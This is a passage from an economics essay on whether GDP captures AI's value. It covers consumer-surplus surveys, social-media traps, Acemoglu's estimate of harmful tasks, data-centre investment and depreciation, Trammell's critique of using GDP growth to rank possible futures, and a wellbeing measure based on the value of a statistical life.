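How often people used the tools predicted their valuations best. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Men, older people and Asian Americans also gave higher valuations than otherwise similar users. Income and a college degree made little difference among users. But richer households are more likely to use the tools, and *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) found that this gap widened between 2022 and 2024. The gap between younger and older households also widened.

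### Work that people do at home

Much of the benefit to consumers may come through household production, the unpaid work that GDP leaves out, such as comparing insurance policies or helping a child with homework.

Blank and his co-authors looked for such time savings in the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions a chatbot could take over. Households with higher scores were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, and the researchers compared changes in their browsing with changes among similar households with lower scores. They did not compare users directly with non-users because someone who starts using ChatGPT may also have just started a degree or lost a job, which could itself change their browsing.

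Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied the time a household spent on leisure sites by about 4.5 and left the time on productive sites, including ChatGPT, unchanged. People mostly used the chatbot for productive tasks. In the half-hours when they visited it, about 80% of their browsing was productive, 25 percentage points more than in matched browsing by households that never used it. People probably did the same chores faster, or more chores in the same time, and spent the time they saved on entertainment. Using a model of how households divide their time, the researchers estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

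The 4.5 estimate is less certain than it looks. A household one standard deviation higher on the score spent about 4% more time on leisure sites and was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1.5 on the log scale, or a factor of 4.5. If something else raised leisure browsing among the high scorers by only 1%, the result would shift by 0.4 on that scale. The 95% interval for the factor is also wide, from about 1.1 to 18. The two groups' browsing did move in parallel in the year before ChatGPT, which is reassuring. But the data cover only home computers, not phones or anything people do offline, so some of the extra leisure time may have moved from the phone or the television.

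People seem to keep some of the time they save at work too. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers and found a correlation of only 0.008 between the time AI saved them and the change in their output. Workers used the time for other tasks and for leisure on the job, and those who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even if their output was flat. GDP would not rise in such a case, though the workers are better off. The benefit is smaller if AI takes over the part of the job they enjoyed, and it may not last if employers notice the spare time.

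### How far to trust the dollar figures

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The Stanford team defends measuring the amount people demand because users already have these tools, which is the standard view among economists. Still, what people pay is a useful check. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9% paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less.

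Low payments don't prove that the tools are worth little. The free versions are good, and Egan and colleagues found that consumers treat rival services as close substitutes, so competition holds prices down and leaves buyers with much of the surplus. But the card records raise doubt about the survey sample. In the survey, 25.5% of respondents said they had a paid subscription. If respondents were typical of all users, about 14% of adults under 65 would have one. Part of the gap between that figure and the card records comes from subscriptions that employers pay for, which only the survey counts. The rest may be because people who answer online surveys are unusually keen on AI, in which case applying their average to 115 million users overstates the total.

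Another weakness is that the questions are hypothetical, though it's unclear whether this raises or lowers the answers. People often overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, but Brynjolfsson reports that valuations of Facebook were higher when the choice was real. Embarrassment can also lower the answers. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) concluded from an experiment with 1,989 Americans that stigma pushes the stated demand for AI companions below the real demand. Brynjolfsson's team argues that any bias probably stays similar from one survey to the next, so the growth is more reliable than the level. But the team's own results vary a good deal. Its surveys from December 2024 and March 2025 gave a preliminary median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, while another small survey, from December 2024, gave a median of $0.52 for all generative AI tools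 together.

Caoui (2025) estimated the growth differently, from people's choices between pairs of anonymous chatbot answers, and found that surplus per user rose by 38% to 54% between 2024 and 2025. This supports the view that the tools were becoming more valuable. The dollar equivalent, $37.4 to $52.9 a month, is probably not independent of the July 2025 survey, since it implies a starting level of about $98, the same as that survey's mean.

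The value people place on AI tools also depends on the alternatives. Asking people to give up every AI tool at once avoids the mistake of valuing ChatGPT as though Gemini did not exist, but their answers still depend on how good search engines are. The net benefit of automation should be measured against a world without it, where the alternatives might have been better than they are now. Suppose Marlow's customers would demand $5 a month to give up its software agent, because the company no longer employs anyone to answer the phone. The software is worth $5 a month to them today, but its arrival may not have made them better off. Something similar could be happening online, where people have moved from sites like Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow to chatbots. If those sites decay, chatbots will become harder to give up even if they are no more useful than before.

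The amount people demand to give up a product may also reflect habit, as when a smoker wants a lot of money to go a month without cigarettes. Some people even use products that they wish did not exist. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use, but nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots. The one-month horizon also matters. In hypothetical questions about Facebook, people wanted only about ten times as much to give it up for a year as for a month, perhaps because they expected to adjust. If the same held for AI, the March 2026 surplus would be $144 billion. The researchers think the bias could equally go the other way, because losing AI for a year might be worse than losing it for twelve separate months.

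The $172 billion figure for AI is entirely consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out, so dividing it by American GDP of roughly $30 trillion does not show that AI adds about 0.6%. Paid services can also produce a large surplus. By Brynjolfsson's preliminary figures, the average American spends $31 a month on video and audio streaming and gets a surplus of $166 on top. Electricity and running water at home had some of the highest valuations.

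Adding the surplus from a new good to GDP can make sense for estimating growth, since the surplus was zero before the good arrived. But it doesn't show how large AI is relative to the rest of the economy unless the surplus from everything else is added too. Some of the $172 billion may also be in GDP already. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and part of what they would miss without it is help producing things their employers sell.

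## The case that GDP counts harm and cost as gain

GDP excludes most of what people gain from free software, and it includes spending that leaves nobody better off. It can rise when people buy a harmful product, pay to protect themselves from a new danger, or build machines that wear out in a few years. Pollution is the best-known harm that GDP leaves out. GDP also stays the same when workers lose pay but output is unchanged, because owners or customers gain what the workers lose.

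### Products that people wish did not exist

People normally benefit from the products they choose to use, or they would stop using them. But they may not benefit when other people's use of a product makes life worse for anyone without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students.

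Each student named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate an account for four weeks. A random draw gave them a reason to answer truthfully, as in the Dutch camera lottery. The researchers then varied what the other students would do. In the last version, they asked what a student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief, gives the averages.

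| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users quit alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Users quit, and the researchers ask other students to quit too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone quits, average among users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone quits, average including non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit on their own, but would have paid $24 for the whole campus to quit. The main reason people gave for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users named. General irritation with phones doesn't fully explain these results, because only 5% of participants said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

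The experiment gives less clear evidence of how many people are trapped. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, fewer put a negative value on the platform (46%) than preferred a world without it (57%). A four-week break on one campus also differs from a world without TikTok, and students probably care more than most adults about what their peers do online.

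These results are a problem for anyone who wants to correct GDP by adding consumer surplus. The surveys that valued Facebook and generative AI asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service while everyone else kept it. For TikTok, that question gives a benefit of $55 per user, even though the average user would pay to have the platform removed from campus. GDP would be closer to the truth in this case because it leaves out the $55.

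### Acemoglu's "bad tasks"

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used an earlier version of these results to ask how far GDP could mislead about AI. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, considered new activities that bring in revenue but make people worse off, such as deepfakes, manipulative advertising, addictive social media and AI-aided attacks on computers. He wrote welfare as consumption minus harm to others, so that:

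change in welfare = change in output − change in harm

In the 2023 version of the experiment, users wanted to be paid an average of $53 a month to leave one of the platforms while others stayed, but would have paid $19 for everyone to leave. Acemoglu assumed that a platform could collect the full $53 from each user. Output then rises by $53 per user and welfare falls by $19, so the harm is $72. Welfare therefore falls by about 36 cents (19/53) for each dollar of revenue.

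Next he estimated how much activity of this kind there is. The revenues of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X came to $460 billion, or 1.64% of American GDP. Spending on computer security was at least $78 billion, or 0.28%, and he assumed that attackers spent a third as much. The total is about 2% of GDP, and 2% × 0.36 = 0.72%. In this illustration GDP appears to rise by 2% while welfare falls by 0.72%. (One passage of the published article prints the product as 0.072%, but the introduction and conclusion have the correct figure.)

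The 2% is too high, partly because Acemoglu divided the worldwide revenues of Meta ($130 billion), Alphabet ($307 billion) and Snapchat ($4.6 billion) by American GDP. These companies earn very roughly half their revenue outside the United States. The $16 billion for TikTok covers only its American business. Alphabet also makes much of its money from search, and Acemoglu concedes that search advertising may be less manipulative than the rest. The table makes the corrections one at a time, starting with the experiment's final figures, which average $51 and $15.

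| Version | Activity, % of GDP | Loss per dollar | Welfare loss, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Final experimental figures | 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Also counting half the revenue of Meta, Alphabet and Snapchat | 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Also leaving out Alphabet | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Acemoglu's estimate leaves out non-users, who would have paid even more than users to be rid of the platforms. He points out that the harm per dollar of revenue is larger if platforms collect less than $53 a month from each user. But it's doubtful that this activity would add 2% to GDP, since most of it is advertising, which is an intermediate good.

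The calculation shows that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions, but it gives little evidence of how far they diverge. Acemoglu calls it "extremely preliminary" and doesn't subtract the result from his main estimate of AI's benefits.

### Are AI products like TikTok?

In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Acemoglu had no evidence that most new AI products would be bad. Cowen also doubted the analogy with social media. He argued that people use an image generator like Midjourney because they enjoy it, not because their friends have it, all the while wishing it would go away.

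Cowen also complains that Acemoglu ignored good new products, which can be worth much more than a small cost saving on an old one. In Acemoglu's own model, good new tasks raise output and wages, possibly by a lot, yet he put numbers only on the bad ones. He says this is because good new tasks are hard to measure, the industry is more interested in automation and in making money from personal data, and better outcomes may require new laws and institutions.

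The first reason is weak, since bad tasks are also hard to measure and he measured them anyway. The second looks weaker than it did in 2024, now that people say in surveys that they would want large sums to give up generative AI. But those surveys asked only how much people would want if they gave up the tools while everyone else kept them. Some uses of AI may be traps. A student who would rather write their own essays may feel forced to use a chatbot because the rest of the class does, and a job applicant may feel the same about cover letters. Cowen's question about Midjourney is the right one, and researchers could answer it with the experiment Bursztyn's team ran.

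The objections weaken a forecast that AI will reduce welfare more than they weaken the case against GDP. GDP misleads even if most new products aren't harmful, because it counts a dollar spent on a trap the same as a dollar spent on anything else.

### Spending on protection

Suppose AI makes scam calls cheap and convincing, and each of Marlow's 100,000 customers starts paying $10 a year for software that screens calls. Statisticians count this $1 million of consumer spending just as they would count $1 million of home care, but the customers are at best as safe as they were before the scams.

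Whether total GDP rises depends on who does the work. If the software company hires people who had no job, real GDP goes up by $1 million. If it hires people who were making something else, GDP stays about the same, and the country loses what they used to make. GDP doesn't show the loss in either case.

Purchases by businesses are counted differently. If Marlow pays a security firm $0.5 million a year to watch its network, the payment is an intermediate cost. The security firm adds $0.5 million more value and Marlow adds $0.5 million less, so GDP doesn't change. If Marlow instead buys a security program that will last for several years, the purchase counts as investment and GDP rises. The common claim that GDP counts defensive spending as a gain is therefore true of spending by households and governments, and of business spending on long-lived assets, but not of the routine services that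 firms buy from one another.

On Acemoglu's figures, security spending and attacks together cost about $104 billion, or 0.37% of American GDP. He applied the same 0.36 ratio to this money, which gives a loss of 0.13%, but that ratio comes from an experiment on TikTok and has no obvious bearing on computer security. If attackers and defenders only cancel each other out, their labour and equipment produce nothing that anyone wants for its own sake, and the loss is closer to the full 0.37%. Most of this spending existed before generative AI, so a judgement of AI should count only the increase that AI causes.

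Statisticians could try to subtract defensive spending from GDP, but they would have to decide what counts as defence, since even heating and food protect people from cold and hunger. The call-screening software isn't a waste either, because customers who buy it lose less to scammers than they otherwise would. The scams cause the harm, which GDP doesn't record.

### Data centres

Statisticians count a server as a final good in the year a company buys it, because the company will use it for several years. A data centre therefore adds to GDP while it is being built and equipped, before it provides any service. At that stage, the only extra consumption comes from the wages and profits that the building work generates.

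This is happening on a large scale. American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, mainly because investment accelerated (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*). The Bureau had first estimated 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributed the revision to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

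Much of the equipment is imported. A $10 million server from Taiwan adds $10 million to investment and $10 million to imports. Statisticians subtract imports, so the server's net effect on American GDP is zero. Reports that imports "lowered" growth can mislead, because the investment wouldn't have happened without the imported server, so the useful figure is investment minus imports.

The national accounts have no line for AI, so there is no official figure for its contribution to growth. The closest available estimate uses a method from Federal Reserve staff. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions to growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, and adjusts for net imports of computers and parts. These categories include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost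 to GDP* (2026) reported that this method gave a contribution of about 0.73 points in the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at a rate of 2.1%. Net imports took off 0.45 points.

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) of the bank ING found a similar share for the year to the second quarter. Technology investment accounted for 50% of growth on the broadest definition, 44% counting only computers and software, and 36% after subtracting net imports.

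The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) put the subtraction at about 1.5 points. That quarter may be unusual, because companies were hurrying to import equipment before a new tariff took effect in December. Equipment that has arrived but is not yet installed counts as inventories, so leaving inventories out of the comparison understates the net contribution.

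Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth in 2025 varied even more. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026) lists economist Jason Furman's figure of 92% of growth in the first half of the year, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's estimate of 39% for the third quarter, and the Goldman Sachs chief economist's view that the contribution for the year was "basically zero". These estimates covered different periods and kinds of spending.

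None of these figures measures AI's effect relative to the no-automation path, because some of the money and labour would otherwise have gone into other things. Knightley notes that other business investment fell, year on year, for six quarters in a row up to early 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. The AI boom has also raised consumption through share prices. Knightley estimates that gains since ChatGPT's release have added about $144 billion a year to household spending, or about 0.44% of GDP. That spending could fall if investors lower their expectations of what AI will earn.

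People can also mistake the construction boom for evidence that AI makes workers more productive. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, and building data centres raises output. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* made this objection to Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that American productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025 showed that the benefits of AI were arriving. He also cited fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%. The Bureau's figure for that quarter is now 0.2%, as Brown's chart shows.

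### Why short-lived chips matter

Investment still has value, since a data centre may provide useful services for years. But part of each year's output must be used to replace machines that have worn out or become obsolete. GDP includes that part, which net domestic product leaves out.

In the original example, Marlow paid $0.8 million a year for a software subscription, and real GDP rose by $2.1 million. Suppose Marlow instead buys the software outright for $2.4 million, and it lasts three years. The purchase counts as investment in the first year, and the software loses $0.8 million of its value in each of the three years.

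| Change from the no-automation path | Subscription: GDP | Purchase: GDP | Purchase: net domestic product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $2.1m | $4.5m | $3.7m |
| Year 2 | $2.1m | $2.1m | $1.3m |
| Year 3 | $2.1m | $2.1m | $1.3m |
| Total | $6.3m | $8.7m | $6.3m |

Households get the same broadband and home care whether Marlow buys the software or rents it. Over three years, however, the gain in GDP is 38% larger if Marlow buys. The total gain in net domestic product is the same for buying as for renting, but too much of it is still counted in the first year.

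The gap between GDP and net domestic product is wider for equipment that wears out quickly. A country might spend $100 billion on buildings that last 40 years and $100 billion on chips that last five. If each loses value evenly over its life, the buildings lose $2.5 billion a year and the chips lose $20 billion. If the buildings produce services worth $7.5 billion a year and the chips $25 billion, the owners have $5 billion a year left in each case after setting aside enough to replace them. The chips add more than three times as much to GDP as the buildings, but the same amount to net domestic product.

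Soto and colleagues point out that most of the value in a data centre is in the equipment rather than the building, and show that the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen steeply for years. A chip that still works loses value when a newer one can do the same job for less. Shortages may be slowing this loss for now, since computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker.

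Net domestic product can also be inaccurate, because statisticians assume service lives for machines rather than observe how fast each one loses value. If they assumed five years for the $100 billion of chips and the chips were worthless after three, they would deduct $20 billion a year when the true loss was about $33 billion. Net domestic product would be about $13 billion too high in each of those three years.

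### Why Acemoglu prefers TFP

Acemoglu's answer to the investment problem is to use total factor productivity. He estimated that AI would reduce costs by an average of 14.4% in tasks that make up 4.6% of GDP, which raises TFP by 0.66% over ten years. Higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to have more machines, and those machines produce more output. In his model:

growth in consumption = growth in TFP ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

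Capital's share is 0.43, so consumption grows by 0.66 ÷ (1 − 0.43) = 1.16%. If the stock of machines grows only in step with output, GDP also rises by 1.16%. If AI sets off a bigger investment boom, GDP rises by 1.56%, but consumption still rises by 1.16%. The other 0.4 percentage points go into buying and replacing the extra machines. Companies keep buying machines until the last one only just earns back its cost, so adding a few more leaves almost nothing extra for consumers.

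The 0.66% figure relies on experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier, and the tools are far more capable now. The argument about consumption doesn't depend on that figure's size.

Cowen calls this approach odd. He argues that consumer welfare depends on total consumer and producer surplus, which TFP does not fully capture, and that the cost of extra investment does not cancel the gains from an innovation. Acemoglu's formula doesn't cancel those gains, because consumption still rises by 1.16%. But Cowen is right about new and free products. Acemoglu's model has only one final good, so it cannot include new products. Economists calculate TFP from the same output figures as GDP, so it misses the same free services.

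The model also assumes that everyone who wants work has it. If some people can't find work, a rise in TFP may not increase output or consumption, as in the case where none of Marlow's agents found another job.

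## The case that GDP growth cannot rank possible futures

Better data could fix many of the faults described so far, but Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that a deeper one would remain. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he imagines a phone call from 2046 that reveals which of two possible futures has happened. He thinks we should often hope for the one in which real GDP grew more slowly.

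The economy's actual path and the path it would have taken without automation contain nearly the same goods over a year or two, but they may contain very different ones over decades. Trammell thinks real GDP cannot support comparisons between paths whose goods differ that much.

### When real GDP growth equals growth in wellbeing

Leaving aside investment, government and trade, the growth rate of real GDP is:

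growth = sum over goods of sᵢ × gᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of spending on good i, and gᵢ is the growth in its quantity. This average equals the growth of wellbeing if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, meaning that people spend the same proportion on each good as they get richer. If someone on $20,000 a year spends 10% of it on food, someone on $2 million does too. Economists can then describe preferences with a wellbeing function U that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles. The proof takes three steps.

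1. People buy each good until its price is in proportion to the extra wellbeing from one more unit, Uᵢ. If an apple costs twice as much as an orange, the last apple must add twice as much wellbeing. So the spending share of good i is Uᵢxᵢ divided by the sum of Uⱼxⱼ over all goods, where x is quantity.
2. Because doubling every quantity doubles U, that sum equals U itself (a result called Euler's theorem). So sᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ/U.
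3. Growth is therefore the sum of Uᵢ × xᵢgᵢ, divided by U. Since xᵢgᵢ is the increase in the quantity of good i, Uᵢ × xᵢgᵢ is the wellbeing that the increase adds. Adding up all the goods gives the total rise in U, so real GDP growth equals the percentage growth in U.

For example, suppose U is the square root of apples times oranges, so everyone splits their budget evenly between the two. If apples grow by 2% and oranges by 4%, real GDP and U both grow by 3%.

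Trammell accepts that, under these conditions, better measurement could make real GDP a perfect guide. Surveys like those behind GDP-B could estimate the value of new goods that GDP misses, and similar estimates could cover housework, leisure or better weather. But real preferences are not homothetic. Trammell points out that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

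### Food and string quartets

Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music too, so they are better off. But real GDP growth falls, because it becomes a weighted average of 5% and 1%.

Suppose that c units of either good give a person c/(1 + c) units of wellbeing, a simple case of Trammell's formula. One unit gives 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and no amount gives more than 1. A person's total wellbeing is the sum of what they get from the two goods. Quartets go on sale when people have 4 units of food, and people start with 1 unit of quartets.

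| Years since quartets went on sale | Quartets' share of spending | Real GDP growth | Wellbeing | Wellbeing if nobody had invented quartets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 2.6% | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 79% | 1.8% | 1.49 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.3% | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0% | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Real GDP would have grown by 5% a year throughout without quartets, but with them growth falls towards 1%. Food becomes so plentiful that extra food is worth almost nothing. Its price collapses relative to the price of a concert, and nearly all spending moves to concerts, whose output grows slowly. Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease.

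After 50 years, food output is 11.5 times its starting level, and so is real GDP in the world without quartets. In the world with quartets, real GDP is only 2.5 times its starting level if statisticians leave out the jump from no quartets to some, as they usually do with new goods. If they counted that jump in full, real GDP would rise about fivefold when quartets arrived, but the world without quartets would still overtake after about 53 years. Better measurement of new goods would therefore only delay the point at which real GDP ranks the two worlds wrongly.

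The example also shows that real GDP is path-dependent, meaning that its level depends on an economy's history as well as its current output. Suppose that after 50 years the musicians retire one by one until none are left. People now have 11.5 times as much food as at the start and no music, just as they would if nobody had invented the quartet. But because music dominates spending, each retirement counts as negative growth. Even with the initial jump counted in full, real GDP ends at about a fifth of its starting level. A country that never had the quartet would have the same food and no music, but its real GDP would be about 60 times higher.

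Something like this can happen in real data. In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein (2021) used the Covid-19 recession, when spending patterns shifted abruptly, to show that real consumption can change between two dates even if every price and quantity returns to where it started. Index-number specialists have known about the problem since at least the 1970s.

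Going back to the prices of one fixed base year would remove the path dependence but create a different problem. Trammell imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. Real GDP would rise enormously at the old price of orange juice, although people would have little use for the extra juice.

### Why richer countries still look better off

Oulton, Pritchett and Lewis, and Jones and Klenow give evidence that people in countries with higher GDP per head live better, but this does not mean that GDP growth can rank possible futures. Trammell shows why with a list of goods that people could invent in order. The first grows at 5% a year, the second at 5/2%, the third at 5/3%, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, real GDP growth eventually falls to 5/n per cent. Each extra invention makes people better off but lowers eventual growth, so ranking these futures by real GDP growth exactly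 reverses their ranking by wellbeing.

But in this imaginary world, a country with higher real GDP in a given year is better off, because every country chooses from the same list of goods and the richer one can afford more of each. A boom year is better than a recession year for the same reason. A later century is better than an earlier one because it has new goods as well as more of the old ones. Comparisons between countries or decades therefore cannot establish that a future with faster growth is better.

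The example is extreme, since newer goods don't necessarily grow more slowly than older ones. Trammell acknowledges that semiconductors have grown much faster than musical performances. He gives two reasons why a future with more variety could still grow more slowly. Researchers who have more products to improve can spend less time on each, and producers who improve with practice do so slowly while a product is new, expensive and rare.

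Trammell doesn't estimate how likely each future is, because he doubts that people could agree on the odds. His claim that the correlation across futures is weak is therefore a judgement, supported by examples of how the correlation could fail. Horii (2025), by contrast, modelled an economy in which products have life cycles, and found that long-run real GDP growth stays closely related to growth in money-metric utility. This measures wellbeing in money, usually as the spending that a person would need at fixed prices to be as well off as they are now. Oberfield (2023), in *Inequality and Measured Growth*, reached a result closer to Trammell's. In his model, wellbeing improves at the same rate along two growth paths that have different measured productivity growth. The statistics are misleading because they give little weight to price cuts on goods that a household does not yet buy, even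 though the household benefits from those cuts when it later becomes rich enough to buy the goods.

### How much this has mattered so far

Changing spending patterns seem to have had a moderate effect on American growth so far. Baqaee and Burstein studied the shift in spending from manufactured goods, where productivity rose quickly, to services such as health care, where it rose slowly. Total factor productivity grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014, and would have grown by 78% if industries had kept their 1947 shares. If the shift happened only because people became richer or older or changed their tastes, the right comparison uses the preferences of today's consumers, who care more about health care than people did in the 1950s. On that basis productivity grew by 47%. The gap between 60% and 47% is about 0.13 percentage points a year.

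Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, estimated the correction from the spending of American households at different incomes between 1955 and 2019. Prices rose by about 700% for the goods that the richest households bought and 875% for those that the poorest bought. The usual method shows real consumption per household growing by 2.07% a year. The correction lowers this to 1.89% when measured in 2019 prices, but raises it when measured in 1955 prices. Both corrected figures are defensible, and both are close to the usual one.

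These studies are only weak evidence against Trammell, because they compare two points on the path the United States actually took, where he expects GDP to do fairly well. Baqaee and Burstein also assume that statisticians measure prices correctly, which sets aside the problem of missing new goods.

The argument is also weak against using GDP to judge small changes. When output of a good rises by 1%, people would pay about 1% of what they already spend on it for the increase, whether or not preferences are homothetic. Trammell's objection applies to forecasts of the next 20 or 50 years of automation, but barely to Marlow's software, because the software doesn't change the list of goods that the country produces.

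### Growth after full automation

Forecasters often argue that if machines could do every job, economic growth would be explosive. Suppose robots can produce everything, including more robots. If the economy invests a share s of its output in new robots, and each robot could build A robots a year, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A. With s at 20% and A at 5, the robots double every year, and with homothetic preferences real GDP doubles too. Growth would speed up as robots became better at building robots. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell takes this as a minimum for how fast machines could eventually multiply. The growth rate would then be about one million to ten million times today's.

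Trammell calls this a powerful argument and treats it as the natural central case for a fully automated world. But if preferences are not homothetic, people may move their spending to whatever the machines are still slow at making. He built a model with an endless list of goods, in which the economy gets better at making each one ever faster until it becomes free and unlimited. Spending then moves to goods that are still scarce. Books work somewhat like this, since anyone can open unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, and readers spend their money on new books instead. In the model, production of every good explodes at some point, yet real GDP growth stays at 400% a year, a figure that comes from the numbers he chose to keep the sums simple.

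He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently holds real GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. If a government banned renting beaches and hiring other people, everyone would have to spend their money on things that robots make. Real GDP would grow explosively, but people would be worse off, as they would be if a government banned string quartets to raise growth.

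If full automation does happen without such a limit, Trammell's middle range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. Combining the two cases, he puts the chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate at about one half:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

These are his own guesses, and the width of the range is more informative than its middle. If he is right, a country could automate nearly everything and still report modest growth. Economists who concluded from this that automation had done little for people could be badly wrong. A very high growth rate would be just as hard to interpret.

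### Measuring wellbeing by what people pay to stay alive

Trammell doubts that any one index can replace GDP for every purpose. To track how well off people are, he suggests a measure he developed with the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The Jones and Klenow welfare measure described earlier takes real consumption as an input, so it has the same path dependence as GDP. Trammell and Jones (2026) avoid using real consumption in *When GDP Misleads*.

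Pethokoukis (2026), in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, quotes the example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Nothing on sale in 1836 would have saved him, so a measure of living standards has to capture the value of goods that did not yet exist.

Their measure uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, the VSL is $1,000 × 10,000, or $10 million. The formula for it is:

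VSL = W ÷ m

Lifetime wellbeing, W, is the wellbeing a person expects from the rest of their life. The marginal utility of spending, m, is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. A person who dies loses W, and dividing W by m converts that loss into dollars. If the rest of someone's life is worth 200 units of wellbeing and an extra dollar is worth 0.00002 units, their VSL is $10 million.

Nobody can observe W or m directly, but the formula links their growth rates:

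growth of W = growth of VSL + growth of m

People's saving reveals the growth of m. A dollar saved at 5% interest becomes $1.05 next year. If people also discount next year's wellbeing by 1%, they will keep saving until a dollar next year is worth about 4% less to them than a dollar now. So m falls at the interest rate minus the rate at which people discount the future, which economists call the rate of time preference. This gives the result:

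growth of W = growth of VSL + time preference − interest rate

The formula needs no price index, because inflation raises the VSL and normally the interest rate. In principle it also covers new goods, cleaner air and political freedom, because all of these make people value staying alive more. It should handle products like TikTok better than a survey about giving up one app, since it values a person's whole life, including any harm from everyone else using the app.

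### Results for the United States

Trammell and Jones estimate that the lifetime wellbeing of Americans has risen more than fivefold since 1940. By the usual method, which puts real consumption into a fixed formula, it has only about doubled. They suggest that new and better goods may explain the gap by raising the maximum wellbeing that people can get from spending.

Trammell and Jones's slides from March 2026 give a breakdown by period. For 1940 to 1980, they used estimates by the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, who compared the pay of workers in more and less dangerous jobs. Trammell and Jones joined these estimates to the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. They set time preference at 1% and added one percentage point to the interest rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. Investors accept a low return on bills because they are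 easy to sell, so the bill rate alone would understate the return that savers require.

| Period | Growth of VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Over the whole period, lifetime wellbeing grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by about 6.9 over 84 years. All of the gain came before 1980, when lifetime wellbeing reached 8.7 times its 1940 level. It then fell by about a fifth as Americans gained personal computers, the internet and smartphones.

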